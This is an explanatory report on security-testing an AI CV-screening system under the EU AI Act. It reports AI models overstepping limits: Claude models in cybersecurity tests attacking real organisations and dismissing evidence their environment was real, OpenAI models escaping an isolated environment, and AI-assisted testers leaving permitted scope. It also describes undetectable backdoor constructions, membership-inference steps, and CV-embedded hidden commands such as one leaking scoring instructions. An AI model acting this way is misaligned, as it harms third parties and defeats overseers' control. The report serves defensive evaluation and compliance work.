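The benchmark study *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* reports similar results. Some techniques could flag poisoned models, but none reliably revealed the backdoor, and a search was likely to find jailbreaks instead. A provider that uses a scanner should first test it on copies of the model in which it has planted several backdoors, including one that shifts scores only slightly. If the scanner misses those, finding nothing in the original model is very weak evidence that it has no backdoor.

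### Backdoors that no inspection can find

Better tools alone would not be enough to detect some backdoors. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company secretly sells customers instructions for altering the last few digits of the amount they request so that the model approves the loan.

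The first construction uses a digital signature. The company adds a hidden check that reverses the model's answer if certain unimportant digits of an application form a valid signature of the rest. Otherwise, the model behaves normally. A tester who can only submit applications would have to forge a signature to find even one case where the model misbehaves. The method works with any model, but the guarantee does not extend to a tester who can read the model's parameters.

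The second construction does apply to that tester. The company uses the agreed training method and data, but chooses the "random" numbers used in training in a special way. No efficient program can then distinguish the model from one trained honestly, even with access to all the parameters and training data. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for two simple types of model, not for large language models, and the proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in practice.

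Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that if an attacker can influence training only through the labels of examples, as in Scenario D, a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn the trigger rule. This is because the training process itself has to learn the rule from those labels. The defender still has to obtain examples that set off the backdoor, which may be the hardest part. The proof does not apply to a supplier, who can edit the parameters directly or choose the random numbers.

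A provider that builds on someone else's pre-trained model therefore cannot show by testing that the model has no backdoor. ETSI's standard requires the provider to repeat evaluations on any released model it intends to use. Repeating them can reveal a faulty or substituted model, but not a well-hidden trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues also showed that signature-based backdoors can survive further training, and that adding noise to inputs disables a backdoor only if the provider knows roughly how much the attacker changes them.

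Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues later showed in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) that defenders can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. Their methods depend on mathematical regularities in the correct answers, but CV scoring has no obvious ones.

The provider can still look for evidence about who trained the model and how, which is one reason the supplier's duty to give technical access matters. It can also have a second model, from an unrelated supplier, score the same CVs, and send any CVs with very different scores to a person. A trigger planted by one supplier would be unlikely to work on the other's model, although poisoned web pages could affect both. For a CV screener built on a major supplier's model, the remaining risk is probably small, since few people could plant such a backdoor and most of them would have more profitable uses for it. The risk is higher for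 a model downloaded from an anonymous account.

### Four ways to leak

Confidentiality attacks differ in what the attacker learns:

- Membership inference reveals whether a particular record was in the training data.
- Training-data extraction recovers the data itself, such as an applicant's telephone number.
- Model inversion uses the model's outputs to work out sensitive facts about the training data, such as a salary that someone left off her CV.
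- Model copying uses many queries and answers to build a working imitation of the model.

To test whether training data can be extracted, the tester adds 50 invented CVs with unique telephone numbers to the training data. After training, she gives the model the beginning of each CV and counts how many of the telephone numbers it completes correctly. She has to test the model directly because the CV screener returns only a score. The result shows what a thief could extract from a stolen copy of the model.

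To test for inversion, she removes the salary from some of the training CVs, tries to infer it from the model's behaviour, and compares the result with the guesses of someone who has never used the model. She counts only an improvement on those guesses as leakage, because anyone can estimate an engineer's salary from the job title.

To test whether the system can be copied, the tester submits 1,000 CVs, then 10,000, trains an imitation on the scores and compares the two systems' shortlists for new applicants. If 17 of the 20 names match after 10,000 queries, the provider needs to know how long an attacker would take to make that many queries. Rate limits help by increasing that time.

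Hidden instructions can also leak, even when the system outputs only a score. For example, someone with a recruiter's account could upload a CV containing a command to return 90 if the scoring instructions mention university rankings and 10 if they do not.

### The membership test, step by step

Membership inference has the most developed test. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) describes membership inference as the most general form of data leakage. It is also the attack in scenario E, in which an employer checks up on an employee.

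Training on a CV that a recruiter marked "suitable" tends to raise its score. A high score alone proves little, though, because a strong CV would do well anyway. The test has to estimate what this particular CV would score with and without having been in the training data. The best-known method is the likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, from Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*. Adapted to the CV system, it works like this:

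1. Put the employee's CV in a large pool of similar CVs. Train 128 reference models, each on a random half of the pool, so that about 64 of them have seen her CV.
2. Score her CV with every reference model. Divide each score by 100 to get p, and calculate φ = ln(p / (1 − p)). This makes the values roughly follow a bell curve.
3. Fit one curve to the models that trained on her CV and another to those that did not.
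4. Score her CV with the real system, and calculate how many times more likely the result is under the first curve than under the second.
5. If this ratio exceeds a threshold, conclude that her CV was in the training data. Choose the threshold by testing CVs that certainly were not.

Suppose the models trained on her CV have an average φ of 2.0 (a score of about 88), the others average 1.0 (about 73), and both curves have a standard deviation of 0.5. The real system scores her at 90, so φ is ln 9, or about 2.2. That is 0.4 standard deviations from the first average and 2.4 from the second. The ratio is e^((2.4² − 0.4²)/2), or about 16, which is fairly strong evidence that she applied.

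Few employers would train 128 models to spy on their staff, but a tester who uses a weaker attack will underestimate how much the model leaks. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (2026) describes a version of the 128-model attack that takes less computation and needs only models trained without the CV. For routine checks after each retraining, the provider can calculate the ratio of the model's error on new data to its error on the training data. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that this ratio is closely related to LiRA's success.

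### Why average accuracy misleads

Carlini and colleagues argue that testers should report an attack's true-positive rate (the share of training records it identifies) at a false-positive rate (the share of other records it wrongly flags) of 0.1% or less. In a hypothetical example that shows why, a tester tries two attacks on 10,000 CVs from the training data and 10,000 others. An employer then uses both attacks on 1,000 employees, 50 of whom have CVs in the training data.

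| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Members found, out of 10,000 | 5,500 | 1,010 |
| Non-members wrongly flagged, out of 10,000 | 4,500 | 10 |
| Average accuracy | 55% | 55% |
| Employees flagged | About 455 | About 6 |
| Of these, really in the data | About 28 | About 5 |

Both attacks have an average accuracy of 55%, barely better than chance. The employer learns almost nothing from the first, since about 94% of the people it flags never applied. The second exposes about five people with near certainty. A provider that reported only the average accuracy would overlook the harm to those five people.

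Measuring such low rates takes a lot of data. With 1,000 non-member CVs, a rate of 0.1% corresponds to a single CV, and one more case arising by chance would double the rate.

### Results for language models

A model leaks more about data it has seen several times. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models to run LiRA, a membership inference attack, on language models with up to about 1 billion parameters. When the models saw each text once, as is common in the first stage of training, the attack's AUROC stayed below 0.7. For one small model, it rose from 0.620 to 0.744 when the model saw half as much text twice. They found no correlation between membership inference and extraction, so a good result on one test is not evidence about the other.

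Fine-tuning usually involves several passes through a small data set, so the risk is much greater. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, compare a fine-tuned model with the original only on words that the fine-tuned model predicts wrongly. If a text was in the fine-tuning data, fine-tuning will usually have raised the probability of the right word even when the model's prediction is wrong. The attack divides the total increase in probability by the total decrease, and a high ratio suggests that the text was in the fine-tuning data.

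At a false-positive rate of 1%, this attack identified 82.6% of the news articles used to fine-tune GPT-2, a small older model. It identified only 1.5% when the researchers fine-tuned the model with LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. For the larger Llama-2, the figures were 99.0% without LoRA and 17.6% with it. LoRA therefore looks like a good choice for the CV system, but its benefit varies so much between models that the provider still has to measure it.

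The attack needs the probability of every word, which a recruiter's account does not show. Scenario E therefore needs two tests, one through a recruiter's account and one with full access to the model, in case somebody steals or shares it.

### The dispute over membership benchmarks

Many published success rates are unreliable because of how researchers chose the non-members. They commonly treated texts from before a model's cut-off date as members and newer texts as non-members. Hayes and colleagues note that such studies reported AUROCs of about 0.8.

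*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) showed that benchmark texts from the training data can often be separated from other texts without using the model, for instance by checking whether a text dates from before or after 2023. *FiMMIA* (2025) used simple classifiers and found the same fault in most of the newer benchmarks it tested. A high score on such a benchmark may therefore reflect how well an attack recognises recent text.

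*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) goes further and argues that, without a proper sample of non-members, nobody can know how often an attack raises false alarms, however good the attack is. This is a serious obstacle for an outsider trying to prove that a company used her data. Models can still leak information about their training data, since Hayes and colleagues beat random guessing in a properly controlled test.

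The provider is in a much better position than an outsider because it controls the training. It can set aside 10,000 randomly chosen CVs before training and use them as non-members. It should not compare last year's applicants with this year's, whose CVs will mention newer software and more recent dates. As a check, the tester can train a simple program to tell the two groups apart by their text alone. If the program does better than chance, the groups are unsuitable.

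### Differential privacy

A membership test measures what one attack achieved, and a better attack may achieve more. Differential privacy provides an upper limit that holds for every attack. It is a property of the training method, not of a particular model. Take two training sets, D and D′, that differ in one record. A method is differentially private, with parameters ε and δ, if the following holds for every such pair and every set S of possible models:

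P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ

If ε is small, the provider would have been almost as likely to end up with the same model without any one person's CV. The second parameter, δ, is a tiny allowance for cases where this fails. The definition limits the true-positive rate of a membership inference attack to e^ε times its false-positive rate, plus δ.

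To achieve this, the training software limits how much any single record can change the parameters, and then adds random noise. The noise makes the model less accurate, especially if ε is small or there is little data. The limits in the table follow from the definition if δ is ignored, and the accuracy figures are invented.

| ε | Highest possible true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1% | Agreement with honest recruiters |
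|---|---|---|
| No differential privacy | 100% | 81% |
| 8 | Almost 100% | 79% |
| 3 | 2.0% | 76% |
| 1 | 0.27% | 70% |

Differential privacy with an ε of 8 guarantees very little protection against this attack, although the noise may provide more in practice. An ε of 1 gives a strong guarantee, but in this example the model gets many more applicants wrong. The extra errors tend to fall most heavily on people with unusual backgrounds, because the noise hides patterns that appear in only a few records. The provider should therefore measure the loss of accuracy for each group before choosing ε.

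The guarantee applies to each record separately, so someone with five CVs in the data gets a limit based on 5ε. It does not cover a supplier's earlier training or prevent anyone from copying the model. It also limits the influence of a single false mark in scenario D, but for 50 false marks the exponent is 50 times as large, which makes the limit meaningless.

Membership tests are still worth running on a model trained with differential privacy, because they can expose mistakes in the software. For example, a provider's claim of an ε of 1 with a negligible δ is wrong if LiRA reliably finds 2% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

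## How is it shown that security controls work?

A security control is a measure that prevents, detects, responds to, resolves or limits an attack. A provider can choose a sound control, such as a privacy method, and still program it wrongly. Before relying on a control, the provider has to establish that its design suits the attack, that the version on sale contains it, and that it works under attack.

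### Design, installation and operation

US auditors of company accounts make a similar distinction. An older audit standard on the website of the SEC, the US financial regulator, has separate headings for testing "design effectiveness" and "operating effectiveness". NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* includes checking whether controls are "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome". The last part matters because a control can operate as intended and still be useless. For example, a parser that reliably deletes white text does nothing about pale grey text, and checking the installation will not reveal that gap.

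The table applies this to the rule that removes invisible text from CVs.

| Claim | Evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The design is sound | A review of the rule against the known ways of hiding text | Whether anyone has programmed it |
| The release contains the control | Code and settings read from the release itself, identified by its cryptographic hash | Whether the rule works on real files |
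| The control works under attack | Uploads of manipulated CVs, with a record of the text that reached the model | How it copes with attacks nobody tried |

A policy document is at most evidence of how a control is designed, and a sentence such as "all uploads shall be sanitised" barely describes a design. A screenshot of the settings shows that a setting was enabled on one machine at one moment. That machine may have been a test server, and the setting may have no effect.

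*Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* (2026), a paper on AI built into operating systems, grades evidence in a similar way. A policy statement ranks lowest, then a design or configuration that others can inspect, then a record of the control running or a completed test. The highest grade requires negative cases, a statement of coverage and uncertainty, and repeat tests after changes. The paper records the grade separately from the test result, which is sensible because strong evidence may show that a control fails.

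The tester can check many controls by attempting the forbidden action on something harmless. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) suggests this for limits on what an AI agent may write to a live system. The CV tester could log in as a recruiter at one employer and try to open an invented applicant's file at another.

It is harder to prove that a control refused something for the right reason. *SoK* (2026), a study of product evaluations under the Common Criteria, gives the example of a wrong password. A recording of the network traffic shows an encrypted exchange and a closed connection, but not why the connection closed. A failed CV upload is just as ambiguous, because the server may have run out of memory. The tester should upload two files that are identical except that one contains the forbidden feature, then check that the harmless file is accepted and that the log records the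 right reason for rejecting the other.

Signatures are also weak evidence that a control works. The Center for Audit Quality (2019), which represents US audit firms, warns that confirming a sign-off provides "little or no evidence by itself" about whether a review is effective. Likewise, recorded approvals of interview invitations prove only that recruiters clicked the approval button, not that they reviewed the invitations effectively.

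### The control matrix

The matrix has a row for each of the five attack scenarios and a column for each of the five verbs in Article 15(5). Each filled cell gives one invented control and one invented test. In the last column, "control" has the Act's narrower sense of limiting the damage.

| Scenario | Prevent | Detect | Respond | Resolve | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A.** Malformed PDF | Parser without network access. *Test:* a file that tries to contact an outside server | Crash alarm. *Test:* crash the parser and time the alert | Quarantine of the file. *Test:* check that other uploads continue | Parser update. *Test:* rerun every file that caused a crash | Parser account that can read only one file at a time. *Test:* take over the parser and try to open another CV |
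| **B.** Rewording | Training on reworded CVs. *Test:* new rewordings | – | – | Model update once a trick becomes public. *Test:* the trick and fresh variants | Recruiter reads a random sample from below the top 20. *Test:* plant strong CVs there and count how many the recruiter rescues |
| **C.** Hidden command | Removal of invisible text. *Test:* read the text that reaches the model | Comparison of the extracted text with the visible page. *Test:* share of manipulated CVs flagged | Hold for human review. *Test:* check that a held CV gets no rank | Rescoring of the vacancy. *Test:* check that displaced applicants regain their places | Separate request for each CV. *Test:* a command to lower other applicants' scores |
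| **D.** False marks | Two-step login. *Test:* log in with a stolen password alone | Alarm for unusual marking. *Test:* false marks added quickly and slowly | Suspension of the account. *Test:* check that its marks stay out of retraining | Rollback to an earlier model. *Test:* timed rehearsal | Cap on marks per account. *Test:* exceed it and count the marks in the training data |
| **E.** Membership queries | Scores shown in bands of ten. *Test:* membership inference through a recruiter's account | Alarm for near-identical CVs. *Test:* 300 versions of one CV | Account lock. *Test:* check that the next query returns no score | – | Deletion of CVs from the training data after a year. *Test:* look for expired CVs in the next training set |

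Article 15(5) requires these measures only "where appropriate", so a cell may stay empty if the provider can justify it. Scenario B has no detector because one would penalise applicants who follow ordinary career advice. Without detection, there is no individual CV to respond to. In scenario E, once an employer learns that an employee has applied elsewhere, the disclosure cannot be undone. The provider should test the remaining measures in these rows more thoroughly, because the system relies on them more.

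A filled cell may also cover only part of the scenario. For example, two-step login stops a thief who has a recruiter's password, but not a recruiter who misuses their own access.

Detection should have its own column even where prevention works. CEN's draft standard defines detection as identifying the "occurrence or attempted occurrence" of an attack, so failed attacks count. A parser that silently deletes hidden text prevents an attack without detecting it. If the parser also recorded each deletion, the provider would notice when 50 applicants tried the same trick in one week.

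### Replaying attacks and timing alerts

The tester first collects the attacks from earlier tests, including those that exploited flaws the provider has since fixed, and runs them against the exact build that customers will receive. Her records must identify that build. The *SoK* study of Common Criteria evaluations describes evidence that gave a version number but could not be linked to the software delivered for testing. It also warns that changing the build halfway through can invalidate weeks of recorded results, so the provider should freeze the release before the tester starts.

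To measure detection, the tester mixes the attacks with ordinary uploads and doesn't tell the staff who handle alerts. Suppose she submits 200 CVs with hidden commands and the system flags 170 of them, a detection rate of 85%. If 20 of the 200 reached the top 20, and the system flagged only 4 of those, it detected just 20% of the attacks that did any harm. The overall rate can overstate how well the system detects harmful attacks, because crude attacks are often the easiest both to block and to detect.

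The time to an alert should run from the upload until a person reads the warning. An average can hide that warnings sent on Friday evening go unread until Monday. For the CV system, the natural deadline is when the recruiter opens the shortlist, because afterwards the provider can only repair the damage.

Replaying past incidents can show how monitors fail. Anthropic tested several monitors on replays of three real incidents in which its Claude models had broken into outside systems. Its new live monitors caught such behaviour reliably. A monitor that read the models' written reasoning afterwards missed the most worrying case, because that reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. A provider that uses a language model to review suspicious CVs should likewise test whether the text of a CV can mislead the reviewing model.

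### Switching a control off

To find out what a control contributes, the tester switches it off in a test copy and repeats the attacks. Switching off one control at a time can give misleading results when two controls cover the same attack. The figures below are invented and refer to 2,000 runs of scenario C.

| Controls switched on | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Removal of invisible text and comparison with the page | 30 |
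| Removal only | 34 |
| Comparison only | 36 |
| Neither | 410 |

Judging by the middle rows, the provider could remove either control, but not both, with almost no loss of protection. The overlap is valuable because if one control fails, the other still works.

Some controls make no difference to the success rate and are still necessary. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) studied an AI agent that e-mailed contacts for a licensed firm. The agent's record-keeping component had no effect on any outcome. Without records, the firm could have shown a regulator the e-mails that were sent, but not the 219 ineligible contacts that the agent had collected and discarded.

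### Can the logs reconstruct the attack?

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. It lists the fields to record only for remote biometric identification, so providers of other systems have to work out what an investigator would need. ETSI's baseline standard also requires developers to keep an audit trail covering models, data sets and prompts, and operators to log system and user actions.

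A practical test needs two people. One carries out an attack and writes down what she did and when. The other tries to establish from the logs alone which file caused the problem, what text reached the model, which versions of the model and scoring instructions were running, who saw the score, and which applicants lost their places. If he cannot name those applicants, the provider cannot rescore them and has no working control for the "resolve" cell of scenario C.

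The attacker should then use an administrator's account to try to erase her traces. *Compliance Evidence in the Automotive Supply Chain* (2026) found that fabrication succeeded where a record was the only evidence of an event. It recommends a second, independent source of evidence, and records that reveal any later alteration. The attacker's own notes provide the second source during the test, but in normal operation the provider needs another, such as a copy of the logs that its administrators cannot change.

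### Rehearsing a rollback and a stop

ETSI's standard requires developers and operators to test their incident and recovery plans, and recommends that operators be able to restore a "known good state". In scenario D, that means returning to a model trained before the false marks arrived. If someone stole a recruiter's password on 3 March, a rehearsal could go like this:

1. Staff identify the last model trained only on marks from before 3 March.
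2. They restore it together with the parser, scoring instructions and settings that belonged to it.
3. They score 100 reference CVs and compare the results with scores saved when that model was new.
4. They replay the known attacks, because the older version may lack later fixes.
5. They rescore the affected applicants and record how long the whole process took.

Step 4 is easy to forget. A rollback that removes poisoned data may also bring back a parser that lets hidden text through. If it does, staff should keep the new parser and check that it works with the old model. The theft may have happened earlier than anyone thinks, so the provider should keep several older models.

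Article 14 requires human oversight, including, where appropriate, a way for a person to halt the system in a safe state. The tester should ask the person who will oversee the CV screener to stop it during a busy period, without an engineer's help. The tester then checks what happened to the CVs in the queue. If the system gave them scores of 0 or lost them, it halted in an unsafe state. The stop also has to work when other parts of the system fail. For example, if the stop button is behind the normal login page, the overseer can't reach it when an attacker has disabled the login service.

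### Ordinary penetration testing

In a penetration test, authorised testers behave like attackers and try to break into a system. The provider needs one because the draft AI standard leaves ordinary IT security to other rules, and because an intruder can often go around the AI-specific controls. For the CV system, the testers would examine at least these areas:

- **Accounts:** whether an outsider can guess or reset a recruiter's password, and whether one employer can see another's applicants by changing a number in a web address.
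- **Interfaces:** whether anyone can send text straight to the scoring service and so avoid the parser and all its checks.
- **Hosting:** whether model files, logs or backups are open to the internet, and whether a break-in on one server leads to the others.

Testers usually work in a staging environment, a copy of the system that no customer uses. The danger is that the copy differs from the system customers do use. In an extreme case of such a difference, Volkswagen's cars contained software that detected official emissions tests and ran the full emissions controls only during them. *Compliance Evidence in the Automotive Supply Chain* notes that the company's records were internally consistent, so inspecting the documents alone could not have exposed the deception.

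Tests in a staging environment can unintentionally give misleading results. Its alerts may go to the tester's screen, while the real system's alerts go to a mailbox nobody reads. It may handle 50 CVs a night without trouble, while the real system receives 5,000 and its checks time out. The real system may also keep an old upload address open for one large customer, and a copy built from the current plans would not include it.

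The provider can use a program to compare the versions, settings, permissions and open addresses of the test and real environments, then investigate every difference. Before the first launch, it is better to attack the real environment while it contains only invented applicants. After launch, the provider can repeat a few harmless tests there with an invented vacancy, so that no real applicant loses a place.

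### Attacks that combine weaknesses

The matrix treats each scenario separately, but an attacker can combine them. Suppose the penetration testers find a weak password reset, which they rate as moderate because a recruiter's account cannot change CVs. But the account shows scores, which help an attacker reword unqualified applicants' CVs to get them into the top 20. The attacker can then use the same account to mark those applicants as suitable, and the next retraining will use the false marks.

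A composite exercise gives a red team a goal, such as placing an unqualified applicant on the shortlist, and lets it choose the route. Only a few managers know about the exercise, so the team also tests whether staff notice and react. The provider should record what happened at each step, because blocking any one of them would have stopped the attack. In this example, the cheapest remedy is probably to fix the password reset.

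One red team will not find every vulnerability. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten professionals attack a university network of about 8,000 devices. The professionals found 49 different vulnerabilities, most of which were each found by only one or two people.

### AI agents as testers

The same experiment included AI agents. The best, ARTEMIS, came second overall, and 9 of its 11 reported findings were valid. One version cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. ARTEMIS raised more false alarms than the humans and struggled with programs that need a mouse and screen. The agents used models from 2025, so the results probably understate what current models can do.

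*SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence up to November 2026 on finding flaws in real software. AI agents can now find vulnerabilities and prove that they are real without human help, and their reports are about as reliable as an expert's. Independent firms confirmed 90.6% of 1,752 assessed findings by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Freely downloadable models have reached a similar standard, so attackers have such tools too. If a provider doesn't run an agent against its own parser, an attacker may find the flaws first.

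These percentages measure how many reported flaws are real, not how many real flaws the agents miss. In *From Controlled to the Wild*, Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026) measured misses by running agents on three applications with 108 known vulnerabilities. No set-up found them all in one run. Combining three runs nearly doubled the share found by one set-up, but for another it mainly added false alarms. Most of the researchers work for Ethiack, a penetration-testing company. A provider should plan several runs and have a person check each finding.

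People and AI agents seem to work best together, though with less discipline. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 40 testers eight hours to attack identical networks and let half of them use an AI coding agent.

| | With AI | Without AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of findings | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Testers with a finding on the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | No |
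| Testers who went outside the permitted scope | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 | Yes |
| Actions outside the scope | 505 | 8 | 73 |

The agent working alone found many flaws on the outer servers but never got past them. The testers without AI found 16 flaws that the assisted group missed, 11 of them rated high or critical. One of these testers also had the best individual score. These results are a good reason to keep some human-only testing. The scope violations are more worrying, because the testers were supposed to be supervising the agent.

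All this evidence concerns ordinary software and networks. It supports using agents for scenario A and for penetration testing, but does not show how well agents would find wording that inflates a CV's score.

### Keeping a test away from real systems

In 2026, AI models under cybersecurity testing broke into real organisations. Anthropic disclosed its first three cases on 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, and a fourth in September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. In all four, a Claude model was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

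One model attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. Another, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Two of the three organisations in the first disclosure had noticed nothing before Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third.

In July, Anthropic regarded the incidents mainly as operational failures. By September, it had concluded that the models had also been reckless and had explained away evidence that their surroundings were real. A closed connection would have prevented the incidents whatever the models believed. But a closed connection is not always enough. Earlier that summer, OpenAI's models had escaped from an isolated environment by exploiting an unknown vulnerability.

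Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out rules for outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. Adapted to the CV system, they would be:

- **Block the internet by default.** The agent may reach only the test copy and its own model, and the tester checks this before every run. E-mails go to a dummy server.
- **Test the enclosure first.** Under close supervision and without internet access, the agent tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds.
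- **Make sure the task is possible.** If the target is offline, an agent may look for another one.
- **State the scope as an instruction.** "Do not access the internet" is better than "you have no internet access", which may be false.
- **Monitor the run live.** The monitor knows the scope, ends the run if the agent leaves it and alerts a person.

The provider should also use company names and web addresses that belong to nobody, and passwords that work nowhere else. These precautions matter most with a model that has few safeguards, which testers may well prefer. Yu and colleagues chose their model partly because it rarely interrupted authorised attacks, and two of the agents in Lin and colleagues' study refused the task altogether.

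A test can't be fully isolated when its target is the provider's live hosting. Lin and colleagues had one person watch the agents at all times and stop them if necessary, while the university's IT staff monitored the network. No agent left the permitted scope. A provider could do the same and also use a firewall to block every address outside the agreed list, so that safety doesn't depend on the observer reacting in time.

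## What result is good enough?

Suppose a test of the CV-screening system ends with 30 successful injections in 2,000 runs. The AI Act contains no figure to compare this with. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity, and Article 9 requires the provider to choose its own thresholds in advance. Article 15(2), shown on the European Commission's page, requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness. The paragraph does not name cybersecurity, though "any other relevant performance metrics" might cover it. In May 2026 the Commission was still planning guidelines on how to meet the high-risk obligations, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

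### What "appropriate" can mean

"Good enough" could mean "in line with the state of the art", which Article 8 requires providers to take into account. The draft risk-management standard prEN 18228, previewed in iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, equates the state of the art with generally accepted good practice and does not require providers to use experimental research. This suits providers, who can point to what their competitors do. But Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, found a nearly identical definition vague to the point of circularity, because it was unclear whether standards follow the state of the art or determine it. Good practice also doesn't work very well against prompt injection. Nasr and colleagues showed that a provider could install a widely used filter and still let through more than 90% of adaptive attacks.

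"Appropriate" can also mean proportionate to the harm. Fraser and Bello y Villarino take four factors from negligence law: how likely the harm is, how severe it is, what precautions cost, and how much they reduce the product's usefulness. They suggest a safety engineering rule called ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), under which a company can generally omit a precaution only if its burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

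For the CV system, the provider can at least estimate the number of people harmed. Suppose its customers fill 10,000 vacancies a year with 200 applicants each. In Zhang and colleagues' study, fewer than about 1 résumé in 1,000 contained a hidden instruction. At that rate, the system would face up to 2,000 attempts a year. If 0.5% of them succeed, 10 people lose a place on a shortlist. If a trick spreads until 5% of applicants use it, 500 people lose their places at the same success rate. The provider can hardly call a lost place trivial, because the draft standard recognises that people who depend on an AI system's decisions for their livelihood may be a vulnerable group.

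A third possible meaning is "no worse than the process replaced". Fraser and Bello y Villarino note that it would be undesirable to raise the cost of a system that protects people's rights or safety better than the status quo. The comparison has to be for the same attack. Recruiters reading CVs on paper are probably swayed by polished wording, so this standard might be fairly lenient on scenario B. They never see white text, so on scenario C it would be stricter than the other two standards. Scale also matters, because a trick that fools the model works at every company that uses it, rather than only at one recruiter's company.

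Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, interpret "appropriate" as a balance between the system's intended purpose, the state of the art and the acceptable remaining risk. They don't expect a system to resist every attack, because attackers adapt. They also conclude that the Act demands slightly less for cybersecurity than for robustness. The Act's wording supports this, since it requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults but only "resilient" to attacks. They leave the thresholds to future work.

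*Regulating AI Agents* refers readers to this analysis but uses "robustness" for resistance to deliberate attacks, which Nolte and colleagues put under cybersecurity. Someone who treats attacks as a robustness issue may apply the stricter wording to them. Nolte and colleagues' classification fits Article 15 better, because attacks appear only in paragraph 5, which covers cybersecurity.

### Fixed thresholds or case-by-case reasons?

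People who want firmer thresholds distrust the provider's judgment. Fraser and Bello y Villarino point out that commercial providers have an interest in resolving doubts in the way that lowers their costs. The provider of a recruitment system also assesses its own system, so nobody else corrects these decisions before the product goes on sale.

Vague limits can also encourage concealment. In 2010 the Commission objected to a medical-device standard that let manufacturers weigh the cost of reducing risks further. According to Fraser and Bello y Villarino, the notified bodies' association then complained that it was unclear when manufacturers could stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised clients to keep their cost calculations in a separate document.

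*Lost in Vagueness* argues that generic standards leave too much room for arbitrary choices. It repeats an earlier call for guidance on setting thresholds and proposes a layer of standards for each domain, linked to a regularly updated collection of recommended tests. Because the tolerable loss of performance depends on the use, it does not propose a single threshold for all high-risk systems. A diagnostic tool, for example, should have a tighter limit than a less risky product.

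One reason to have providers justify their results individually is that general numerical thresholds are hard to set. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a US think tank, argued that precise standards are hard to develop for such a new technology and for non-physical harms such as discrimination. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) likewise holds that many of the Act's provisions need case-by-case interpretation. Its list of checks has an assessor examine whether red teaming takes place, but sets no maximum success rate for the attackers. Punzi and colleagues' checklist asks the provider to name its own indicators and numerical thresholds.

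An assurance case is one format for such a justification. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe or secure enough for a stated use. *Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs* (2024) applies this format to language models.

The draft risk-management standard doesn't specify acceptable risk levels either, though it requires "objective criteria for risk acceptability". Unless the cybersecurity standard turns out to contain figures, providers will have to set and justify their own.

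That is probably right for attacks. A legal limit of 1% on the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attacks would have allowed defences that Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks nearly always beat. A regulator could also specify the attacks, but developers would soon train their models on them. A shared set of attacks with a pass mark would still be useful as a minimum, because it would stop the most careless providers. A provider that passed would still have to justify its result against attackers who know its defences.

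### What a clean test proves

The simplest case is a test in which no attack succeeds. Suppose every attempt has the same probability p of success and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the others. The probability of seeing no success in n attempts is then (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

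For 300 attempts, p is 0.0099, or about 1%. If the true rate were higher, a clean result would occur less than 5% of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives approximately p.

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 1% and 100 attempts, this is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

The table shows how many attempts a tester needs to support a given limit with 95% confidence, and what an attacker could achieve if the true rate were exactly at the limit.

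| Limit per attempt | Attempts needed if none succeeds | Attempts needed if one succeeds | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 99% |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 63% |
| 0.5% | 598 | 947 | 39% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 10% |

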